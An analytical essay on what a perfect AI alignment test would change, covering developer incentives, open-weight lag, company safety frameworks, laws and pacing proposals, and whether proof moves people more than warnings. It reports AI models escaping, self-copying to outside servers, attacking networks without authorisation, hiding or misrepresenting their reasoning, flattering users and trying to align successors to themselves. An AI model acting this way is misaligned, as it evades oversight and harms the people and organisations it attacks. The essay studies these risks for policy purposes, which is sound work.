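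A perfect test would reduce these errors if every developer saw the result. They would all know the model was misaligned, but they would still have to estimate how much harm and good it would do. If the test halved the standard deviation of the errors, the chance that at least one of ten developers wrongly favoured deployment would fall from 82% to about 21%. Some risk would remain because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people with the same facts can still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile.

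They also suggest that people who could act alone should demand stronger evidence when more others could do the same. In one example, the action's true value is equally likely to be positive or negative. Someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead on any positive estimate, but one of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and one of four should wait for one above 1. By the same reasoning, a company that finds it is the only one that wants to deploy a failing model should suspect that it has underestimated the danger. Tan sees a form of the curse in the race to AGI, where fear of a rival's weaker safety work can make the most worried developers race hardest.

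A perfect test would not remove differences in values between developers. Suppose nine developers would value deployment at −1, while a tenth would value it at +1 because it cares more about revenue or less about people outside the company. With the original errors, the tenth developer would favour deployment 84% of the time. If the test removed all the errors, the other nine would no longer favour deployment by mistake, but the tenth would favour it every time.

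### How far behind the open-weight models are

The damage a careless developer can do depends partly on how capable its model is. Epoch AI found in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its Capabilities Index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

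Open-weight models may take longer than four months to catch up. At the average rate of about 15 points a year, gaining 8 points takes more than six months. The lag also varies with the task. On a furniture-assembly benchmark, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Semafor reports that AISI, which looked only at hacking ability, found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, the lag was six to ten months. On 70 of AISI's narrower tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as a Claude model released five months before it. The models closest to the frontier on these tasks therefore came from Z.ai and DeepSeek, whose documents described no tests for misalignment, according to the Future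 of Life Institute's audit.

If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. This is an illustration, as AISI says its result does not predict how future models will compare. Leading companies may also be further ahead than this, because AISI compares release dates, which leaves out the time a company spends using a model before releasing it.

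### Defence by verified-aligned models

A leading developer whose model passes the test could use its lead to prepare for failing models from less careful developers. It could find and repair weaknesses in important software, look for signs of an attack, and help other companies align their own models. It could also draw customers away from failing models by offering a better product. Companies could give the aligned model wide access to defend their networks without worrying that it would turn against them, as a failing model might.

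Mythos shows how valuable a short lead can be. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and its partners had about two months to use the model on their own software before the company released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June. No perfect test had verified that Mythos was aligned, and the same ability would have been just as useful to attackers, but the partners had a chance to fix their software first.

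The alignment tax could use up a leader's head start. Open-weight models lag by an average of four months, or about 17 weeks, on Epoch's index. In the earlier example, where a developer needs four training attempts of six weeks each to pass the test, the three extra attempts take 18 weeks. A rival that started four months behind and skipped the test would have caught up by then. If the developer needed only one extra attempt, it would still be about 11 weeks ahead.

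If the leading developer held a model back, its followers might be delayed too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* points out that many open-weight models are trained partly on the output of other companies' systems. Followers would therefore have less to copy while the leader waited. The wait would not slow a developer that relied on its own research.

Defence may also be harder than attack. An attacker needs only one way into a network, while a defender has to close all of them, and repairs help only the organisations that install them. GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's well-defended simulated network suggests that ordinary precautions won't be enough once anyone can download similar models, although human defenders might stop some attacks. A biological attack could be even harder to defend against, because a disease might spread faster than companies could make and distribute a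 vaccine.

Aligned models would be least useful against a failing model that seeks power and can copy itself. Defenders would have to find copies on private computers in many countries, and other governments might regard attempts to shut the copies down as attacks. Defenders would also need to stay ahead of less careful developers. If the leading developer's next model failed the test and stayed out of use, that developer would have to rely on the last model that passed while the others caught up.

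## Company policies and laws on what follows a failed test

A written rule could automatically block the deployment of a model that fails the test, whatever the company's leaders wanted at the time. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require this for misalignment alone, and neither do the main American and European laws. Most of these rules apply to models with dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and they require safeguards or disclosure rather than halting deployment.

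### What developers have promised

Company frameworks consist mostly of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model has a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that these commitments were often vague and thinly justified. He defended them as something like the first version of a product, to be tried out and improved, because mature risk management might take decades. But companies that are free to revise their commitments can also drop them when keeping them becomes expensive.

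Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do useful safety research. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed a training run although no rule required it to, so Transformer's headline about the policy change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was too strong.

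The table compares Anthropic's policy with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Framework | What triggers a duty | What must stop | Who decides | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A serious risk of catastrophe | Development, for a time | Anthropic | No duty to pause without a significant lead |
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Release at High, and also development at Critical, until safeguards are good enough | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
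| Google DeepMind | Critical abilities, including some that could help a model undermine human control | Release, until the company accepts the argument that the model is safe | Google | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

A failed alignment test would matter under these frameworks mainly when the model also had a dangerous ability, because the company would then find it harder to argue that its safeguards were good enough. Google's framework comes closest to covering misalignment itself, because it includes the stealth and awareness that a scheming model would need. But a model could pass the test with those abilities or fail it without them.

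Even when a framework creates a duty, the company can often meet it by adding safeguards. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model with Critical hacking ability on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later, with restrictions on its use for hacking. A company could likewise respond to a failed alignment test by adding more monitoring. OpenAI's promise after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update is closer to a rule about alignment, but it committed the company only to consider such faults as reasons to block a launch. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face incident.

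### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can reasonably make its promise depend on what rivals do. In the worked example's trust dilemma, A did worst when it held back while B deployed. If A promises to hold back only as long as B does, it avoids that result and gives B a reason to hold back too.

If two companies each promise to stop only once the other has stopped, both can carry on forever without breaking their word. Whether such promises achieve anything depends on what the companies do by default. OpenAI's default is restraint, because its safeguards apply until a rival releases something dangerous. Anthropic has a duty to pause only when it is well ahead, so its default is to continue development. If both companies had followed Anthropic's rule in early September 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked their best models level, neither would have had to pause.

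Before relaxing a requirement under its clause, OpenAI would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but the check on overall risk gets weaker as the existing risk grows. If a rival's deployment has already made a catastrophe nearly certain, one more deployment adds almost no risk, so a developer could pass the check and deploy too.

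Conditional promises are also more likely to lapse as the number of developers grows. If each of nine rivals has an independent 5% chance of deploying a failing model, there is a 37% chance that at least one will, releasing the tenth developer from its promise. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival slowed down too, as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

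### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among the risks developers must assess. Developers who sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

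A failed test could start this process, but the Commission would still have to find a serious risk to the public. A misaligned model that only flattered its users would probably not count as one. The Commission's powers also apply to models on the European market, so it could do much less about a model that an American company used only for its own research.

American states have mostly required disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. A failed test might not count as an incident. Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can be a reportable incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

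SB 53 gives company promises some legal force, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. But if the framework includes an exception for rivals' conduct, the developer can use the exception without breaking the law. It can also revise the framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

New York came closer to a ban in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

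SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier illustration, releasing a model six weeks late cost Anthropic nearly $800 million, so a company that thought only of money would pay the fine rather than delay the release. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $67 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

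As introduced in 2025, the California bill SB 813 would let private organisations approved by the state certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. A perfect test would make these certificates far more reliable. But developers could choose not to apply, so the bill would let them deploy a failing model without a certificate.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. An auditor or a board committee could help a bad result reach someone with the power to stop a launch. However, the Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

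None of these laws or agreements would block a model solely for failing an alignment test. Ordinary liability law might still discourage deployment, since a failed perfect test would be strong evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Liability would shift some of the harm from the public to the developer. Mowshowitz supports keeping this liability but thinks it gives companies too little incentive on its own, partly because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

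### Amodei's power to block

Several proposals would go further than current law by "pacing" AI, or controlling how fast it advances. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this would actually involve. He expects governments to try it anyway, and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody works out the rules and their enforcement beforehand.

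Amodei's proposals have become stricter over the year. In June, he proposed that independent experts test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The five principles he published on 30 November would also let the authorities stop a company from training a model or using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

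His first principle would require frontier developers to assess risk whenever they begin training a new model or using it internally, as well as before release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that these assessments would cover alignment. Developers could then no longer skip the test or leave it until just before launch.

Under the second principle, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. People would have more reason to believe the result than if the company had tested its own models, and the result would go to an authority that could block the model even if the company's board objected. Domestic rivals would face the same rule. Amodei argues that compliance has to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger the public.

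The third principle is embedded evaluators, who would do much of the checking. They would have roughly the same access as an employee, and Diario TI compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Someone inside the company is more likely than an outside laboratory to notice if the company is using a different model from the one it submitted for testing.

Under the fourth principle, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. The longer wait would give people time to examine a model whose alignment was uncertain, so a quick and perfect test would make it less necessary for a model that passed. A model that failed would still be misaligned when the wait ended, so the authorities would need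 their power to block it.

Finally, the authorities could stop companies from training or deploying a model above a certain level of ability unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests no figures and would leave a qualified agency to set the levels. Passing a perfect test would be an obvious condition for exceeding a level, but under his plan the regulators would still judge whether the risk was acceptable, and they might allow a model that failed if they thought it harmless.

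### OpenAI's common limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) notes that the limits are meant to apply even to perfectly aligned systems, because humans might lose control of these too. On this view, passing a perfect alignment test would not be enough to justify deployment.

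The proposal is mainly an attempt to get rivals to stop together. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. The plan doesn't say who would verify compliance, and it includes no penalty for breaking the agreement. Altman called it "a high-level idea". The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expects OpenAI to find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree.

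Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested measuring the limits with perplexity (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A lower score means better prediction. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

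Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought. A perfect alignment test would be a strong candidate, since developers could then look for misalignment without trusting what the model writes. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki's plan does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

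A limit on perplexity would also be hard to enforce. Scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens and on the text it uses for the measurement. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity also measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from reasoning, so a developer could have made all of that progress without crossing a perplexity limit.

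### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has given more thought to enforcement. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for American regulators, with tentative numbers.

| Option | Rule | How auditors would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Confirm that no computing power goes to training |
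| Minimum shares | For example, at least 70% of computing power goes to customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes | Inspect the company's use of computing power and confirm publication |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier may help with AI research | Examine what newer models are doing |
| Maximum risk | For example, each company may run an existential risk of less than 1% a month | Several outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the risk |

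It is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, a problem that also affects Anthropic's 14-day wait. The publication rule solves this because auditors would not need to distinguish the two. A company could use its safety allowance to improve its models, but it would bear the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models.

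The first three options would slow down every American developer, whether or not its models had failed a test. They mainly address the fear that rivals will go ahead, and they could work without a reliable test of alignment. The fourth responds more directly to a bad result. The plan gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to align the next model to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should take the misaligned model out of use until it has a good remedy. A limit on risk would encourage companies to do that, and to decide in advance who has the authority to withdraw a model, so that the result of a failed test reaches someone who can act on it.

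The AI Futures Project's suggested limit, a 1% risk of catastrophe per company per month, is very high. Three companies each running that risk would together have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The project suggests a limit this high because it assumes that full-speed development would carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It contrasts its limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

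Even with a perfect test, the assessors would have to estimate how much harm a failing model might do, and companies would press them for low estimates.

### Objections to binding rules

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, an opinion piece in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. He accuses the company of regulatory capture and says its lobbyists want the rules to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the threshold could cover much smaller models too. Sacks fears that a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would have to comply with all the rules.

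The framework that Anthropic published in June would have exempted most start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covered only developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Sacks may have been describing a later draft without those conditions. One argument for a fairly low threshold is that the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier and some of their developers report no misalignment tests. Rules that applied only above 10²⁷ operations might miss the companies most likely to deploy a failing model.

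A cheap, perfect test would weaken the objection about cost, because small developers could comply by running it. But they might still struggle to pay for the repeated training needed to pass.

Governments could also misuse a power to block models, for example to punish a company they disliked. Amodei's June plan limited the power to four specific risks and called for protection against political favouritism. The AI Futures Project thinks its limits on computing power would be harder to abuse than its risk assessments, because they would apply equally to every frontier company and leave less to judgment. A perfect test would make abuse harder, since officials could not honestly dispute the result. They could still test one company's models sooner than another's, or call the same failure dangerous in one case and harmless in another.

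A badly designed rule could also penalize careful companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that regulation should not systematically disadvantage more careful developers, though they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh its dangers. If a law blocked failing models but left testing voluntary, a company could best protect its profits by not testing. The law therefore has to require testing as well.

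American law would not bind Chinese developers, who might overtake American companies that had to wait. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than many people assume. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for six months, Chinese developers would go about six months without new models to copy, and the gap might barely change. Restrictions on training would reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

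Whether that lead is long enough depends on how long the repair takes. Three extra training attempts of six weeks each, as in the earlier example, would take about four months. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. Countries that distrust each other would need a way to check compliance with any such agreement, and Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States start developing the technology for this now.

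## Whether clear proof moves people more than warnings do

A government is unlikely to pass rules this strict, and a board is unlikely to shelve a profitable model, unless they accept that the danger is real. So far they have had only warnings. A perfect test would give them proof, which would probably have more effect. A director who approves a launch after mixed results can later say that the experts disagreed, but after a conclusive failure they would have no such excuse to offer a court, the company's employees or the people the model had harmed.

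Proof would also give rival developers a fact they could all agree on. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers treat a failed evaluation as a shared signal to pause. Their evaluations test for dangerous abilities, so developers could disagree about whether an ability was dangerous enough to justify a pause. A perfect alignment test would settle whether a model was misaligned, so developers could disagree only about how much harm it was likely to cause.

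Those who doubt that proof would change much point to cases where people had plenty of evidence and did little. In most of these cases the evidence was open to dispute, so we need to ask whether uncertainty held people back.

### Smoke and fire alarms

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, begins with a 1968 psychology experiment. Latané and Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had acted independently, with a 75% chance of responding, the chance that a whole group would do nothing would have been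 less than 2%.

According to Yudkowsky, people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argues that AI will never have such an alarm, because people will always be able to dispute the signs.

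In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would never be an indisputable sign that human-level AI is near. A perfect alignment test would produce that kind of sign for misalignment. However, on his account a fire alarm works because it is public, not because it is accurate. If a safety team privately shows five directors that a model has failed, each may be convinced and still wait for someone else to propose cancelling the launch. A less reliable signal that everyone had agreed to act on might do more to stop it.

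One reader of the essay added that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have done fire drills since childhood. Another admitted to normally ignoring the alarms. Developers could likewise decide beforehand who will stop a launch if the model fails the test, and then rehearse stopping it.

### The pandemic as a warning

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, uses the covid pandemic to predict how governments would respond to an AI disaster. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments still did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. A ban would have upset only a small number of researchers, not a large industry. Soares expects governments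 to do even worse with AI, because AI companies have far more money at stake and the danger is more abstract.

The pandemic was only a warning about this research, because nobody has proved that the virus came from a laboratory. An official who thinks it came from animals has no reason to see it as a lesson about laboratories. One reader told Soares that strong evidence of a laboratory origin would lead to significant action, while another replied that people who judge such questions politically would not believe the evidence. Rob Bensinger pointed out that governments had also neglected investment in vaccines, which would help against a virus from any source. Doubt about the virus's origin can't explain that neglect, so the neglect is the best evidence in the discussion that proof would not have been enough.

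Kokotajlo, the forecaster, objected that the pandemic is just one example, and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He suggested there was perhaps a 10% chance of getting governments to behave sensibly about AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader discussing the same essay, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, questioned whether anyone had made the "valiant effort" that Soares said had failed. The only campaign that reader knew of, in the UK, seemed to have gone well.

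Governments have banned chemical weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A reader recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had studied such bans and concluded that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. CFCs had good substitutes, and chemical weapons were of little use to major armies. By this reasoning, a failing model would be easy to ban if an equally good model that passed the test were available. If the alignment tax were high, people might not give up the failing model even with proof that it was misaligned.

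Strong evidence can also lead governments to speed up development. Physicists convinced several governments that nuclear weapons were possible, and the governments hurried to build them. A demonstration that an AI model can break into any network might have the same effect. Proof of misalignment is less likely to, because a government has little use for a weapon it may not be able to control. It could still respond by trying to build one it can control.

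Developers might pay more attention than governments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, told Soares he mainly hoped a warning would influence companies that already took the risk seriously. Two other readers, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated the chance that a warning would prevent a catastrophe.

| Step | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | Less than 10% | 75% |
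| People react well | 80% | 17.5% |
| Their reaction is enough | 70% | 5% |
| All of these happen | Less than 5.6% | 0.66% |

Lifland's 17.5% combines a 50% chance that people worried about AI have a good plan ready with a 35% chance that they have enough influence to carry it out. He and Larsen answered slightly different questions. Lifland asked whether a warning would save a world otherwise heading for disaster, while Larsen's figures may include worlds where alignment would have succeeded anyway. Still, they differed most about whether a good reaction would be enough. Proof that a model was misaligned would mainly improve people's reaction. It would do less to make that reaction sufficient, which depends largely on how hard alignment is.

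### A company that catches its model escaping

On the podcast Consistently Candid (*#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues that we shouldn't be confident that developers would withdraw a dangerous model even if they saw it try to escape.

Suppose a model that writes much of a company's code tries to copy itself to an outside server, and the security team stops it. The team wants to withdraw the model, but the head of engineering says half the company's projects depend on it, and the head of sales says a rival is about to release something similar. Someone else points out that the escape failed, so the safeguards must be working. All of them could believe the model is misaligned and still vote to keep it.

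A perfect test would help if people disagreed about what the model was trying to do when it copied itself. It might have been trying to escape, or it might have misunderstood its task and made a backup. But people who argued for deployment because of cost, competition or the strength of the safeguards could make the same arguments after the test, and they may have more authority than the people who saw the model copy itself.

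OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 only partly fits this prediction. The company paused training after its agents escaped, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But Shlegeris's doubt is about withdrawing models already in use, and OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra after AISI reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

### From a true result to accepted proof

A true result becomes accepted proof only when people who did not produce it believe it. They are more likely to believe it if outsiders can check it, they trust the person who announces it, and nobody can offer a harmless explanation.

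Perhaps only a few hundred people, and possibly none, could follow a technical argument that one advanced AI system is aligned and another is not. Very few airline passengers could check the safety case for a new aircraft either, so they rely on regulators and independent experts. People could similarly rely on a body such as AISI to run the alignment test. They would then have to judge only whether the testers were honest and whether the test had a good record.

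Even a flawless record would not prove that the test was perfect. Suppose testers give it 100 models without revealing which ones are misaligned, and it gets every one right. With 95% confidence, they could rule out only error rates above about 3%. If a director thought before the test that the company's model had a 5% chance of being misaligned, and allows for a 3% error rate, that chance rises to about 63% when the model fails. If the test had been right on all of 300 models, the director could assume an error rate of 1%, and the chance would rise to about 84%.

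A colleague who had started at 50% because of earlier warnings would be 97% sure after the failed test, even with the higher error rate. People who have taken the warnings seriously therefore need less proof to be convinced. The director might also object that such a trial would require models already known to be misaligned, probably because the testers had trained them to misbehave. The test might be less reliable on a model that had become misaligned by accident.

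People also discount warnings that benefit whoever gives them. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, a few days after filing confidentially for its share sale. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some researchers were wary of the pattern, because two months earlier the company had described Mythos as too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly. A company that announced that its own model had failed would be easier to believe, because it would lose sales. People would suspect a rival's motives for announcing the same result.

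Employees can also make themselves more credible by giving something up. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic. He left before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to an NDTV report that September. His sacrifice suggests that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right or give outsiders a way to check.

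People can usually find a harmless explanation when an AI does damage. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, predicted in reply to Soares that people would blame an AI disaster on something specific, such as an evil chief executive. In August 2026, after its Muse model broke into another company's systems, Meta said that a "misconfiguration" in an outside firm's security test had given the model internet access, according to KTVU. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the model attacked another company once it was online.

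A perfect test of Muse would have shown whether the model was part of the problem. Investigators can use a test this way only if they know which model was responsible. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the evaluator Transluce found that their tactics matched earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. It would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, however.

### Asking people in advance

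Pollsters can ask what should happen to a dangerous model, but small changes in wording can have a large effect on the answers. Yudkowsky gives an example from a survey by Grace and colleagues (2017) of 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine learning conferences in 2015. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable. Although the two questions describe almost the same achievement, the first group's combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 44 years, and the second group's gave it a 50% chance within 121 years. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the second group gave later dates partly because they had first answered questions about a series of particular jobs, each harder to automate than the last.

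That survey was about the speed of AI progress, but a poll about stopping dangerous AI would have a similar problem. Respondents might take "dangerous" to mean anything from a chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice to a model that has certainly turned against its makers. To find out how people would respond to a perfect test, pollsters would have to say that the result was certain, describe what customers would lose without the model, and say whether a rival was likely to release a similar one. Experts asked to predict what developers would do would need the same details. Even then, people can tell a pollster that a company should withdraw its model without giving up anything themselves.

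### Employees in 2026

Reactions to real incidents in 2026 are more informative, but many of the people who reacted had already made up their minds. In July, employees of leading developers were among those who signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. It asked for the means to slow AI development later but did not call for an immediate pause. Mowshowitz found in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that senior staff were especially likely to sign.

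The signatories' reasons mainly concerned the future. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gave a very rough 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a current model failed the test, that would support these fears only indirectly.

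In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects slow progress could accept that today's best model is misaligned and still see no reason to slow down, because a misaligned model of modest ability is just a faulty product. Proof of misalignment might therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

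Some people changed their minds after the Hugging Face incident. Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of AI acceleration, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Altman's statement is better evidence of a reaction to events than Amodei's September call for a slowdown, because Amodei had already written in June, before anyone had disclosed the July incidents, that policy was at least a year behind AI's progress. But Altman had a reason to sound worried, since his company's agents had carried out the attack.

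Mowshowitz's change of mind was easier to measure. Before the incident, he would have said that it was too early to force developers to slow down. In August, he considered an argument by Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, that nobody should do capabilities research at a leading developer. Irving said that the danger was now so great that developers were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and that if one stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. Mowshowitz still disagreed, but much less confidently than two weeks earlier. Irving acknowledged that his conclusion depended on how dangerous the situation was, so better evidence of danger could win over people like Mowshowitz.

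By November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models much more capable than the public ones, according to an Axios report relayed by Business Today. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Some advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it, and researchers had found no reliable way to control the models' behaviour in internal tests. Some of the worried employees wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether, while others thought they could fix the problems.

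These employees had much better access to the evidence than the public did, but they still disagreed about what to do. Outsiders had to rely on anonymous accounts of models they could not examine. OpenAI responded that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might hold back releases even when that was expensive, and acknowledged that keeping a model inside the company does not automatically make it safe.

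### Amodei's condition for stopping

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", the Associated Press reported. In a parenthesis in the same sentence, he said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. He did not say what evidence would change the company's mind.

A series of failed tests might change a company's mind, but its confidence in its training method can fall slowly even if the test is never wrong. Suppose Anthropic is 90% confident that its method can produce an aligned model, and that if it can, each attempt has a 25% chance of passing. After eight failures, Anthropic should still be about 47% confident in the method. Its confidence would fall below 10% only after sixteen failures. At six weeks per attempt, that would take nearly two years, and Anthropic could then start again with another method.

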